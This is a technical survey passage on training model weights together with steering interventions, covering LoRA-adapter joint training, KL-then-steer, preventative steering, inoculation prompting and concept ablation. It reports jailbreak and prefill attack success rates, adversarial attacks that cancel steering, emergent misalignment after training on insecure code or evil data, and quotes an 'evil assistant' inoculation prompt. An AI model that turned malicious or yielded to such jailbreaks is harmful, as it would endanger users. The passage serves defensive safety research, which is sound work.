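Suppose a block computes x + ReLU(x), where x comes from the skip connection and ReLU(x) from the MLP. The desired output is |x|. Changing the MLP's output weight multiplies ReLU(x) by α, and a linear module after the block multiplies the whole sum by β.

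| What changes | Output | At x = 3 | At x = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | x + ReLU(x) | 6 | −3 |
| The weight | x + α · ReLU(x) | 3 + 3α | −3 |
| The module | β · (x + ReLU(x)) | 6β | −3β |
| Both | −(x − 2 · ReLU(x)) | 3 | 3 |

Training only the weight fails because the output at x = −3 is −3 for every α. Training only the module fails because β would have to be 0.5 at x = 3 and −1 at x = −3. Training both works because the weight on ReLU(x) can change from 1 to −2 while the module reverses the sign of the result.

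Adila and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the MLP's internal features stay fixed, a weight update and a linear module can together produce almost any linear combination of the block's inputs and those features, and neither can do so alone. Fine-tuning cannot rescale what passes through the skip connection, which has no weights of its own, but the module in effect adds weights there.

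The proof depends on the features being fixed. Full fine-tuning can also change the weight inside the ReLU, so it can produce x + 2 · ReLU(−x), which equals |x|, without any module. A nonlinear module could also succeed alone, by halving positive outputs and reversing the sign of negative ones. The proof therefore shows an advantage over restricted forms of each method, which is relevant to LoRA and linear adapters but has little bearing on full fine-tuning.

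### Why the two parts learn the same thing

When Adila and colleagues simply trained both parts together, the result was barely better than training either one alone. They trace this to the first steps of training. Let R be a matrix with one column per training example, containing the difference between the desired and actual output. Let Y contain the block's outputs and F the MLP's internal features for the same examples. While both updates are still close to zero, squared-error training makes them grow in proportion to

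module: R Yᵀ, weights: R Fᵀ

Both products begin with R, so the module and the weights both tend to write in the directions where the errors are largest. If there is one example and its error is (0, 2), every column of both updates is a multiple of (0, 2), so the module and the weights correct the same error. With many examples, the main directions of the two products could differ, but Adila and colleagues found that they were almost the same at the three layers of a Llama model they examined on Winogrande.

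Their remedy is to keep the two parts' output directions at right angles. LoRA writes its changes through the matrix B, and the adapter writes through W₂. If V is a matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the columns of B, the method replaces W₂ with

(I − VVᵀ) W₂

The projection removes from W₂ every direction that LoRA can write to. For example, if B has the single column (4, 3), then V is (0.8, 0.6). A column (5, 0) in W₂ has a component of 4 along V, so the projection subtracts (3.2, 2.4). This leaves (1.8, −2.4), which is at right angles to (4, 3).

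On 100 Winogrande prompts, the shifts from the adapter and from LoRA were strongly correlated without the projection and almost uncorrelated when it was applied. The projected W₂ still had a norm between 0.8 and 1.4 at every layer, so the projection had not switched the adapter off.

The constraint also rules out the solution for |x| above, because both parts write to the same coordinate. Another solution uses a spare second coordinate, into which the weights copy ReLU(x). If the block's output is (a, b), the module can then add −2a + 3b to the first coordinate. At x = 3, the output is (6, 3) and the module adds −3. At x = −3, the output is (−3, 0) and the module adds 6, so the first coordinate ends up as 3 in both cases. Activations have thousands of coordinates, so there may be enough room for such solutions, but later layers have to ignore what remains in the spare coordinate.

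### The nine results

Adila and colleagues tested joint training on three models and three tasks: GSM8K, Winogrande and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about short passages). They combined a rank-8 LoRA update with a rank-64 adapter, which together have 0.79 percent as many parameters as the model, compared with 0.9 percent for a rank-16 LoRA update. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model and task | Adapter alone | LoRA, rank 8 | LoRA, rank 16 | Full fine-tuning | Joint | Joint, orthogonal |
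|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 31.3 | 31.8 | 31.2 | 32.2 | 31.1 | 31.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, BoolQ | 86.2 | 84.7 | 88.4 | 88.2 | 88.4 | 88.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Winogrande | 52.4 | 57.0 | 64.3 | 58.2 | 56.9 | 59.3 |
| Gemma-3-1B, GSM8K | 21.6 | 22.6 | 23.8 | 23.4 | 22.8 | 24.4 |
| Gemma-3-1B, BoolQ | 81.4 | 84.7 | 84.8 | 83.3 | 84.5 | 84.8 |
| Gemma-3-1B, Winogrande | 50.8 | 51.4 | 51.8 | 51.4 | 51.3 | 50.9 |
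| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 37.3 | 37.6 | 38.3 | 37.0 | 37.9 | 38.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, BoolQ | 90.3 | 91.0 | 91.0 | 91.4 | 90.7 | 91.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, Winogrande | 82.5 | 84.6 | 83.0 | 83.0 | 82.7 | 83.5 |

The orthogonal version has the best score outright in three of the nine rows, by 0.1, 0.6 and 0.5 points. It ties for best in two and loses in four. Adila and colleagues write that joint training beats either method alone by up to 3.8 points. That figure matches the joint method's lead over the rank-8 LoRA update for Llama on BoolQ, where the rank-16 update came within 0.1 points of the joint method.

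Averaged over all nine rows, the rank-16 LoRA update scored 61.8 percent and the orthogonal version 61.4. Most of the difference comes from Llama on Winogrande, where results were very noisy (rank-8 LoRA had a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs in the paper's main comparison). The lead on GSM8K with Qwen is also smaller than the corresponding standard deviation of 0.7 points, but the lead with Gemma is twice its standard deviation of 0.3.

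The evidence for the orthogonality constraint is better than the evidence for joint training as a whole. Joint training with the constraint beat plain joint training in seven rows, tied in one and lost in one, with an average gain of 0.7 points. The constraint seems to help when both parts are trained, but a larger LoRA update works about as well.

The figures for the adapter alone also vary between versions of the paper. Adila and colleagues report that it comes within 0.2 to 0.9 percent of full fine-tuning in the preprint's abstract, and within 0.4 to 1.5 percent in the ICML 2026 abstract.

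All nine tests used ordinary task losses without a control loss, and Adila and colleagues say they did not comprehensively study broader side effects. Their results therefore concern task learning and do not show whether joint training makes steering more precise.

### Source and control losses when the weights move

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues trained a map and a gate under a source loss and a control loss, but kept the model's weights frozen. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains the base weights, a map and a gate together under both losses. The arguments below rest on the form of the losses, not on experiments.

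When the weights are frozen, the target activations are constant. Once the weights can change, the result depends on which model computes the targets. Suppose that rude sentences have the value 0 at some coordinate and polite sentences have the value 4. If the targets come from the model being trained, its weights can multiply this coordinate by zero. Both groups then have the value 0, and the source loss is zero without any steering, even though the model has only lost the information that distinguished the two groups and has not become polite.

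Blocking the gradient through the target activations stops training from moving them to reduce the loss, but they still drift as the weights change. Computing the targets with a frozen copy of the original model prevents this drift. The target then stays at 4, so moving everything to 0 gives a loss of 16. The copy needs to process the target inputs only once.

The control loss also needs the frozen copy. In DSAS, this loss compares steered and unsteered activations from the same network. If both came from the changing model, the loss would restrict only the module, and the weights could freely change how the model processes neutral inputs. The control set should also include target inputs, because the source loss does not measure how the new weights process them.

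Even with a frozen copy, the weights and the module can cancel each other's changes. Suppose the new weights add 2 to the activation of a neutral input and the module subtracts 2. The steered activation equals the original one, so the control loss is zero, but when the module is switched off, the activation is 2 higher than it was originally.

Gradient descent can arrive at such a solution without being pushed towards it. Suppose a source input has to move by 4 and a neutral input should stay where it is. The weights move both by the same amount w, while the module can move the source input by s and the neutral input by n. The total loss is

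(4 − w − s)² + (w + n)²

If w, s and n all start at zero and have the same learning rate, each small step changes w by the sum of the changes in s and n. Therefore w = s + n throughout training, and the only zero-loss solution that satisfies this is w = 4/3, s = 8/3 and n = −4/3. The weights provide a third of the steering, and the module cancels their effect on the neutral input.

An extra control term with the module off removes this solution:

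loss = source loss + γ₁ · control loss (module on) + γ₂ · control loss (module off)

In the example, the extra term is γ₂w². With this term, all terms are zero only if w = 0, s = 4 and n = 0. In a real network, the extra term would penalize hidden changes on the inputs it covers, but it could not rule them out on other inputs.

If the loss term computed with the module off covers only neutral inputs, the weights can still come to produce the steered behavior on source inputs without the module. Including source inputs in that term would keep the unsteered model close to the original on both groups. Training could still adapt the later layers to activations that occur only during steering, which was the main reason for unfreezing the weights.

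### The nearest experiment

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *STR*, trained part of a network together with a steering vector and included a loss computed with steering off. They replaced the MLP at one layer with a transcoder, a wider network that turns its input into many features, most of them zero, and computes the MLP's output from these. On the Gemma models, the transcoder had 65,536 features, and steering could change 256 of them. They updated only the transcoder and the vector during training. They used no gate, and the vector did not depend on the activation.

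The training loss had three parts. The first two applied with steering on: one rewarded the target behaviour, and the other penalised any change in the model's answers to harmful requests. The third applied with steering off and kept the outputs close to the original model's on target examples, harmful requests and general text. The second and third parts used the KL divergence from a frozen copy of the original model. The method includes the frozen copy and the steering-off term from the argument above, but compares outputs instead of activations.

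After training, Yu and colleagues froze the transcoder and set the vector aside. They then fitted new vectors with existing methods to test whether the changed weights would also work with vectors not used in training. The target behaviour was corrigibility, meaning a preference for answers that accept correction or modification. Each cell gives the average probability of the corrigible answer, then the rate of harmful answers to 1,073 requests from datasets not used in training, both in percent.

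| MLP and steering | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, none | 77.1 / 11.4 | 76.7 / 17.2 | 73.2 / 10.9 |
| Replacement, none | 78.5 / 10.9 | 79.3 / 16.3 | 78.2 / 11.1 |
| Original, CAA | 80.3 / 45.9 | 83.2 / 25.8 | 81.5 / 32.8 |
| Replacement, CAA | 79.5 / 14.5 | 82.2 / 14.4 | 84.1 / 12.3 |
| Original, trained vector | 79.7 / 42.5 | 74.1 / 20.4 | 82.0 / 35.0 |
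| Replacement, trained vector | 79.6 / 14.4 | 84.7 / 15.4 | 84.1 / 12.9 |

On the Gemma models, ordinary steering towards corrigibility roughly tripled or quadrupled the rate of harmful answers, and the replacement prevented most of this increase. The replacement helped less when the vector already had a safeguard built in. For example, it made no clear difference to harmful answers on Llama with OPIUM, which includes a safety term when fitting the vector.

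Even with steering off, the models with the replacement chose corrigible answers more often than the originals. On Gemma-3-12B, the probability of a corrigible answer rose from 73.2 to 78.2 percent without steering, almost half the total gain with the trained vector. The weights had therefore learned part of the target behaviour, despite the loss meant to keep the unsteered model unchanged.

The comparison also does not isolate the effect of training the weights and the vector together. The replacement differs from the original MLP in two other ways, its sparse features and its training on harmful requests, and either could explain some of the improvement.

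### Why not simply train the weights?

If the weights are changing, a developer could fine-tune them for the desired behaviour and leave out the module. With joint training, switching off the module no longer restores the original model, which is the main advantage of steering a frozen network. Joint training also needs extra losses to control how the two parts interact. In the nine tests above, a rank-16 LoRA update did about as well as the joint method. The adapter in those tests was always on, so it was in effect another set of weights.

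This objection seems right for a single behaviour that should always be present. The best reply is that joint training can instead teach the weights to respond well to a control that someone sets later. *STR* gives some support to this, since its weights worked with vectors fitted after training.

Adjustable strength alone does not justify a module, because a developer can also scale a LoRA update, as Xu and colleagues did. But a LoRA update needs training for each behaviour, while a model prepared for steering might accept many different controls. A developer could also steer with a concept that the model already represents but that is hard to specify through training examples. *STR* does not test this broader claim, because all its steering vectors had the same target. Models with built-in controls for hundreds or thousands of concepts provide a better test.

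### Models with built-in steering

A concept-bottleneck model makes its predictions partly through units that stand for named concepts, so changing a unit's value should change the output accordingly. But the network can learn not to use the units if the same information reaches the output by another route. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models (2024)* reports that steering with these units was close to random without an added adversarial training module.

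Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe a much larger example, Steerling-8B from the company Guide Labs. It fills in masked tokens in blocks of 64 instead of always predicting the next token. A concept module between the last transformer layer and the output splits each activation h into three parts:

h = k₁K₁ + k₂K₂ + … + û + ε

Each Kᵢ is a learned vector for one of about 33,000 named concepts. Its coefficient kᵢ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on h, so it works like the gate on a steering vector. The second part, û, has the same form but uses concepts without names, and ε is the remainder. Guide Labs trained this module and the rest of the network together on 1.2 trillion tokens. The loss had terms for filling in masked tokens, predicting which concepts appear in a passage, reconstructing h, and keeping the named and unnamed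 parts independent.

Like LoRA and the adapter, the named and unnamed parts can learn the same information, and the independence term addresses this problem. Late in pretraining, their measured dependence rose sharply. A further 150 billion tokens of "mid-training" with a revised penalty reduced it from 1.91 to 1.55.

Madsen and colleagues steer by adding a concept's vector to the activations at every layer from a chosen point onwards. They tested this on 72 concepts, with scores from 0 to 2 for how strongly the concept appeared and for the quality of the text. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two average scores.

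| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| After pretraining, prompting | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| After pretraining, steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Mid-training trial without steering, then steered | 1.208 | 0.989 | 1.088 |
| Mid-training trial with steering, then steered | 1.244 | 1.139 | 1.189 |
| Final mid-trained model, steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

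Building the concepts into the model did not by itself make it easy to steer. After pretraining, about a third of the concepts did not become active at any steering strength. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the model never having received added concept vectors during training.

They therefore inserted four short steering phases into mid-training, in which they added concept vectors to the activations and trained all the weights to respond. One loss increased the concept's coefficient kᵢ, and another made words typical of the concept more likely. They also kept the usual loss for filling in masked tokens, to keep the text coherent.

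The two trial rows show the effect of these phases most directly, because the runs were otherwise the same. Most of the improvement was in text quality. Scores on five general benchmarks changed by at most 1.6 points, some up and some down. But the final model's steering score was about the same as the prompting score before mid-training, so these results do not show that built-in steering is better than a prompt.

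The concept module accounts for about 4 percent of Steerling-8B's parameters. In a comparison of smaller models trained with and without such a module, the module reduced performance slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale. *Interpretability without actionability (2026)* separately tested Steerling-8B on medical cases, with a negative result. According to its full title, such methods "cannot correct language model errors despite near-perfect internal representations". The test replaced the values of the concept coefficients directly instead of adding vectors at earlier layers, so it does not rule out better results from adding vectors.

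In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) present MANCELLE-3B, a model with one network that writes text and another that reads a separate control input, a list of concepts to include or avoid. The first network can attend to the second but not the reverse, so the text cannot overwrite the control.

The list comes from a vocabulary of 844 concepts. During pretraining, it describes the next passage of the document, giving the model information that the preceding text lacks. Using the list improves the model's predictions, so ordinary gradient descent trains the weights to respond to it. Castillo and colleagues also spliced documents together to make the earlier text a less reliable guide to what follows. When the finished model writes by itself, it predicts its own list for each passage, and the user steers the model by shifting this list towards a desired concept.

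Steering had a stronger effect on MANCELLE-3B than the usual methods had on Pythia-2.8B, an older model of similar size. Its main advantage was that the steering was harder to cancel. In one test, another language model searched for additions to the prompt that would remove the concept from the answer. MANCELLE-3B kept 92 percent of its original concept score, while Qwen2.5-3B and SmolLM3-3B, two stronger models steered by prompts, kept 26 and 19 percent.

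Training an ordinary model to follow steering instructions closed much of this gap. A version of Pythia trained this way kept 85 percent of its concept score in the same test, and it steered more strongly than MANCELLE-3B when there was no attack. The gap between the two models was much larger when the attacker could use gradients to optimise the added input. MANCELLE-3B then kept 81 percent of its score, while the trained Pythia kept 33 to 42 percent.

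A smaller experiment by Castillo and colleagues most directly addresses the objection that one should simply train the weights. They compared a 412-million-parameter version with a separate control input to a 399-million-parameter model without one, trained on the same data with the same recipe. After each type of attack on the input, the version with the control input had a concept score between 1.25 and 1.50, while the best method on the ordinary model reached at most 0.83. Both models had trained weights, so the built-in control raised the score beyond what ordinary training achieved.

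This protection holds only if the attacker is limited to the text input. Adding vectors directly to the activations weakened MANCELLE-3B's steering about as much as it weakened other methods. The model also scored slightly lower than the fine-tuned Pythia model on most general benchmarks, for example 35.0 percent against 38.6 on MMLU. Castillo and colleagues attribute the lower scores to repeating the training data almost ten times, which they did because labelling more text with concepts would have taken a lot of computation. They estimate that labelling enough text to avoid any repetition would take about half as much computation as pretraining.

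## Training the weights while a fixed intervention is switched on

A simpler alternative to joint training is to fix the intervention in advance and train only the weights while it is switched on. Researchers have done this in KL-then-steer to prepare a model for steering after deployment, and in preventative steering to produce a model that runs without a steering vector.

### Preparing a model to be steered

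Stickland and colleagues wanted to make Llama-2-chat-7B more resistant to jailbreaks without making it worse at ordinary requests. Their loss, from 2024, is

average over v of KL(model being trained, with v added ‖ original model, without v)

They compute it almost entirely on harmless requests from UltraChat, a large set of general conversations. The steered model comes first in this divergence, which makes the loss more sensitive to tokens that steering makes too likely. In the earlier example, where steering raised a token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01, the divergence was about 0.01. Putting the steered model first raises it to about 0.04. The LoRA update applies to only two of the attention matrices.

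Each training step works as follows:

1. With a probability of 12.5 percent, skip the steering and go straight to step 4.
2. Pick a "bad" concept at random, such as crime or anger, and 5 to 10 pairs of sentences, one about that concept and one about a harmless concept such as tennis. Compute a difference-of-means vector from them.
3. Multiply the vector by a random number between −c and c, where c is the maximum strength, and add it to the activations.
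4. Compute the loss on a batch of 16 conversations and update the LoRA weights.

The random number is negative as often as positive, so the weights cannot reduce the loss much by subtracting a constant. When training included the steering-free batches, the unsteered model scored 6.63 on MT-Bench. It scored 6.44 when training left them out, and the original model scored 6.53. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, so these differences may be noise, but the training did not damage the unsteered model.

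In the main test, Stickland and colleagues steered with a vector computed from harmful and harmless answers. They measured how often ten jailbreak prompts succeeded, and also tried a prefill attack, which starts the model's answer with the opening of a harmful one. As a baseline, they trained a LoRA update with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers.

| Model | Steering strength | Jailbreaks succeeding (%) | Prefill attacks succeeding (%) | MT-Bench |
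|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 20.3 | 92 | 6.53 |
| Original | 0.5 | 19.3 | 86 | 6.05 |
| Original | 0.75 | 17.6 | 74 | 4.67 |
| KL-then-steer | 0 | 20.4 | 90 | 6.63 |
| KL-then-steer | 0.5 | 17.7 | 88 | 6.43 |
| KL-then-steer | 0.75 | 17.6 | 74 | 5.17 |
| DPO | 0 | 14.3 | 78 | 6.43 |
| KL-then-steer and DPO | 0 | 16.2 | 82 | 6.57 |
| KL-then-steer and DPO | 0.125 | 13.5 | 76 | 6.30 |

At a steering strength of 0.75, each attack succeeded as often on the trained model as on the original, but the trained model scored half a point higher on MT-Bench. It still scored almost 1.5 points lower than with no steering. The DPO update without a steering vector stopped more jailbreaks than steering either model at any strength, and kept an MT-Bench score of 6.43. Stickland and colleagues therefore recommend steering as an addition to fine-tuning, not a replacement for it.

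According to the abstract, the best method prevents 44 percent of jailbreak attacks, and the conclusion attributes this to the combination with DPO. No row in the paper's tables gives that figure. The fall from 20.3 to 13.5 percent is a relative reduction of 33 percent. A version with a rank-1 DPO update reached 10.6 percent, a reduction of 48 percent, but its MT-Bench score was only 6.10. In the introduction, the 44 percent appears alongside a loss of just 1.5 percent on MT-Bench. Among the steered models, that loss matches KL-then-steer at strength 0.5 without DPO, which reduced jailbreaks by only 13 percent.

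Using a classifier to decide when to steer can also prevent much of the capability loss that steering causes. When Stickland and colleagues steered only the prompts that a separate model, Llama Guard 2, flagged as unsafe, the original model kept its full MT-Bench score of 6.53 at steering strength 0.5. However, its jailbreak rate was 20.0 percent, so steering had almost no effect on safety. The trained model's rate was 19.2 percent with the same classifier.

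### Why the training does not cancel the steering

The loss has no term that keeps steering effective. Stickland and colleagues acknowledge that, in theory, minimising the loss should weaken the effect of steering on every behaviour. They say steering still works on jailbreaks because these look very different from the ordinary requests used in training, so the weights do not learn to resist steering on them.

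The vectors also differ. Training used vectors from sentences about concepts, while the jailbreak test used vectors from answers to harmful requests. The experiments do not show which difference matters more.

A second test used another new kind of vector, meant to stop the model from agreeing with a wrong answer that the user suggests. The training had not made the model less responsive to this vector. At strength 1, the vector reduced the share of questions on which the model chose the suggested answer from 71 to 41 percent for the original model and from 68 to 35 percent for the trained model. The trained model's accuracy rose from 28 to 41 percent, compared with 37 percent for the original model.

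If the explanation based on prompts is right, the method suits controls meant for unusual inputs but would be a poor choice for changing how a model answers everyday questions. Stickland and colleagues mention steering a model towards a local language as a possible use, but this would require steering on the prompts where the loss discourages it.

### Supplying an unwanted trait during training

Preventative steering is meant to keep a model from learning behavior its developer does not want from fine-tuning data. Such behavior sometimes extends far beyond the subject of the data. For example, training on insecure code can make a model give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

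Suppose the fine-tuning data call for a value of 4 along a trait's direction, and the model currently produces 0. Ordinary fine-tuning closes the gap by changing the weights, which may then produce the trait on other inputs as well. If the trainer adds 4 along that direction during training, there is no gap left for the weights to close. With a vector of strength ε and a learned change w, the squared error is

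(4 − ε − w)²

so training ends at w = 4 − ε. When the trainer removes the vector, only w remains. It is 3 for ε = 1, 0 for ε = 4, and −2 for ε = 6, so a strong enough vector can leave the model with less of the trait than it started with.

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) introduced the method and compared it to a vaccine. The researchers studied three traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination) in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each trait, they computed a difference of means between answers that showed it and answers that showed its opposite. They also built datasets that caused these traits when used for training. One contained only wrong answers to mathematics questions, yet training on it increased all three traits.

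Subtracting the vector after fine-tuning reduced the traits but lowered MMLU scores. Adding it during fine-tuning limited the traits with little or no loss on MMLU. (A stable MMLU score does not rule out other side effects, and Tang and colleagues later found changes in refusal behaviour.)

A follow-up by the same team tested whether a model could learn new facts without becoming more likely to hallucinate. The researchers fine-tuned the Qwen model on 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, each in 20 question-and-answer versions. They compared the two kinds of steering at the strength that brought hallucination back to its original level.

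| Training | Correct answers about the new facts (%) |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | about 6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 93 |
| Fine-tuning, then subtracting the vector | 37 |
| Fine-tuning with preventative steering | 79 |

Preventative steering did much better than steering afterwards and largely preserved MMLU scores. The team calls its drawbacks minor, but accuracy on the new facts was 14 points lower than with ordinary fine-tuning. The weights learned less of the unwanted trait, but also somewhat less of the intended material.

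### Preventative steering and inoculation prompting

A prompt can supply a trait too. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) adds an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples and leaves it out afterwards. In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) tested whether prompts and trait vectors work in the same way. They trained a LoRA update for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on very "evil" answers while adding either the trait vector at one layer or a prompt drawn at random from a set of three.

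To compare the methods fairly, they trained on a version of the data in which every answer was also in capital letters, a harmless trait that the model should still learn. They chose strengths at which both methods interfered about equally with learning the capitals. Another language model assigns the evil score, which runs from 0 to 100.

| | No defence | Preventative steering | Inoculation prompting |
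|---|---|---|---|
| Evil score after training | 91.7 | 33.3 | 31.6 |
| Capital letters, when the data teach them too (%) | 99.4 | 50.8 | 54.8 |
| Training signal along the trait vector, at the start | 0.0122 | −0.0214 | 0.0023 |
| Loss on the training answers, at the start | 3.70 | 3.97 | 3.36 |
| Change along the trait vector after training | +5.7 | −7.0 | +2.2 |

Both methods prevented about two thirds of the evil score, but they also blocked almost half of the harmless trait. Stronger settings prevented nearly all of the evil score and blocked the capitals too.

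The third row gives the cosine similarity between the trait vector and the direction in which gradient descent would move the activations. Without a defence, training pushes towards the trait. Inoculation prompts reduce this push to nearly zero, while preventative steering reverses it. The last row, measured without the vector or prompts, shows that the weights trained with preventative steering moved activations away from the trait.

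The two methods also affect the loss differently. Inoculation prompts lowered it, which fits the idea that a prompt explains the evil answers and leaves less for the weights to learn. The vector raised the loss at its usual strength of 2. Grant and colleagues connect this to the gradient. If the vector v is added to every token, the effect of its strength ε on the loss is

dL/dε = Σ (tokens) gradient of L at that token · v

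A stronger vector lowers the loss while training pushes towards the trait, but raises it once training pushes away from the trait. In the example with a target of 4, the turning point is at ε = 4. On the real data it was at about 0.75, but protection kept improving well beyond that, with the evil score falling from 63.3 at strength 1 to 33.3 at strength 2 and 2.8 at strength 9.

The vaccine explanation therefore covers only part of the effect. At low strengths, the vector supplies the trait, so training doesn't have to build it into the weights. But at the strengths that protect best, the vector supplies too much of the trait, and training changes the weights to counteract it.

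This also explains how preventative steering can remove a trait that a model already has. Grant and colleagues further trained a model they had already made evil on more evil data. With preventative steering, its score was 61 points lower than with ordinary training, while inoculation prompting made a difference of only 0.7 points. Inoculation prompting worked better with one fixed prompt instead of three, but the reductions were still much smaller than with preventative steering.

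Training with a random vector of the same length left 98 percent of the evil score, and training with random prompts left 97 percent. This is evidence against the idea that the weights only learn to show the trait when the vector or prompt is present, because any recognisable cue should then work. But the training context mattered somewhat, because most of the remaining evil expression disappeared when the system prompt in the test differed from the one in training.

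### What the gradient does not explain

Grant and colleagues also changed the gradient directly, without adding a vector or a prompt. During one epoch of training on evil data, they forced the gradient's component along the trait vector to point away from the trait at every layer. The evil score was 0.5, compared with 90.0 for ordinary training. Forcing the component towards the trait produced a score of 97.7 even on normal data, but made the answers much less coherent. The same changes along a random direction had no effect.

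Completely removing the gradient component along the trait vector hardly helped, with a score of 89.6. The model can evidently learn the trait through other directions, so removing the component along one vector is not enough. Removing it during preventative steering weakened the protection, raising the score from 23.6 to 43.2. Removing it during inoculation prompting made no difference. The gradient along the trait vector therefore explains part of the effect of preventative steering and little or none of the effect of inoculation prompting.

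The size of the gradient shift also does not predict which method works better. On Llama-3.1-8B, preventative steering changed the gradient more than inoculation prompting did, but the evil score was 55.8 with steering and 0.9 with prompting. On the Qwen model, the gradient for hallucination reversed strongly, but the hallucination score fell only from 99.3 to 86.0.

The measurement is still useful because it requires no training. It correctly predicted that the evil vector would protect against sycophancy but that the sycophancy vector would do little against evil. A developer could use it to discard unpromising vectors before fine-tuning, then test the rest.

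In *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training*, Chen, Vyas and colleagues (2026) used a vector to help a model learn a skill. For each training question, they computed the difference between the model's activations on the reference answer and on its own answer. They rotated the activations slightly towards this difference while training a LoRA update, then tested the model without a vector. Averaged over three runs, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on GSM8K was 62.8 percent with this method, compared with 58.8 percent with ordinary fine-tuning. Random vectors lowered accuracy. The method did not reliably help with writing code, and on Llama-3.2-3B the average gain was only 0.2 points at the default layer.

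Chen and colleagues think the vector supplies the style and format of the reference answers, so the weights can learn more about how to get the answer right. As evidence, they report that training with the vector changed activations in a direction almost at right angles to it (cosine −0.05), while ordinary training moved them partly along it. This is closer to the vaccine explanation than Grant and colleagues' results are, because the weights neither learned the vector's direction nor shifted activations strongly against it.

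Leaving the vector on during the test made the trained model worse, even though this matched its training conditions more closely. This is possibly because the model is given reference answers during training but has to continue its own answers in the test, so a vector that corrects for the difference between these answers may no longer be appropriate.

### Removing a concept during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes directions from the activations instead of adding one. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, describe the procedure:

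1. Fine-tune the model normally and record how its activations change.
2. Find the main directions of this change, either with PCA or with a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many separate features.
3. Have a person or another language model read the texts that activate each direction most, and select the directions that represent the unwanted concept.
4. Start again from the original model and fine-tune it with those directions removed at three layers.
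5. Stop removing them when training is finished.

If the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the selected directions, the removal replaces an activation h with

h − QQᵀh

Gradients pass through this step as well, so the training signal that reaches earlier layers has no component along the removed directions.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that CAFT reduced emergent misalignment roughly tenfold on two models, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Mistral-Small-24B. The paper also notes the effort required to find and interpret features separately for each model.

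Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested a similar intervention on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct but found the directions without fine-tuning first. Nadaf ran the model on the same answers after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and after one describing the speaker as cautious, then derived the directions from the difference in activations. Removing these directions while fine-tuning on harmful data reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect.

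However, the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in the training data. Riché and colleagues note that any method that blocks learning, even a learning rate of zero, will prevent emergent misalignment. Nadaf's result therefore shows that these directions matter for what the model learns, but not that a trainer can remove the misalignment and keep the rest.

Riché and colleagues designed a test for this distinction. In each of nine experiments, the training data contained one trait the model should learn, such as answering in French, and one it should not, such as sycophancy or giving harmful advice. Preventative steering and inoculation prompting had better trade-offs on average than CAFT, but the uncertainty was large and the ranking varied between experiments. The researchers used a modified version of CAFT that took its directions from a model trained only on the unwanted trait,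 so the original version might have done better or worse.

### Why adding and removing a direction can have similar effects

Preventative steering adds the unwanted trait during training, while CAFT seems to remove it, yet both can keep the trained model from acquiring it. *Persona Vectors* suggests that, for some of its own CAFT results, this may be because the component that CAFT sets to zero was negative to begin with, so setting it to zero would increase it.

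Suppose the model's activations on ordinary text have a component of −3 along the evil direction. Setting it to zero adds 3, as preventative steering with strength 3 would. If the component were +3, setting it to zero would steer away from the trait. Zero has no special meaning here, because activations need not be centred on it.

*Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024) gives an example in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where the refusal component of harmless prompts is not centred near zero, so setting it to zero does not necessarily stop the model from refusing. The component is much closer to zero in gemma-2b-it.

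But CAFT also blocks part of the gradient, which preventative steering does not. CAFT's developers later tested the activation change and the gradient change separately on the two models from their original experiments. Removing the directions from the activations but letting the gradient through unchanged worked almost as well as full CAFT on one model, which fits the suggestion that zeroing acts as steering. On the other model, this did not reduce misalignment at all, while removing only the gradient component recovered most of full CAFT's benefit.

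The explanation therefore seems to apply to some models and not others. It is unclear why removing a gradient component worked on one of the CAFT models but gained Grant and colleagues almost nothing. This may be partly because CAFT's directions come from the changes that fine-tuning makes, whereas a trait vector comes from prompting, and training may produce the same trait through different directions. Nadaf also found no benefit from removing the persona directions from the weight updates, although that is a different calculation from removing them from the gradient at the activations.

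Running the original model with the directions set to zero, without any training, would test whether zeroing alone makes it more or less misaligned. A second test could set the component along those directions to its average value on ordinary text instead of zero, which would avoid most of the accidental steering but still block the gradient.

### How weights adapt to an intervention

In these methods, the weights adapt to the intervention present during training, and the loss determines how. KL-then-steer compares the steered model with the original, so the weights learn to ignore steering on ordinary prompts. Strong preventative steering shifts the model further than the training data require, so the weights learn to oppose the vector. In full joint training, the weights would also adapt to the module, which would still be changing during training.

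The model's adaptation to the intervention can be useful. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a model to refuse harmful requests while every known refusal direction is disabled. The model then has to learn another way to refuse, which serves as a backup if an attacker later disables the original directions.

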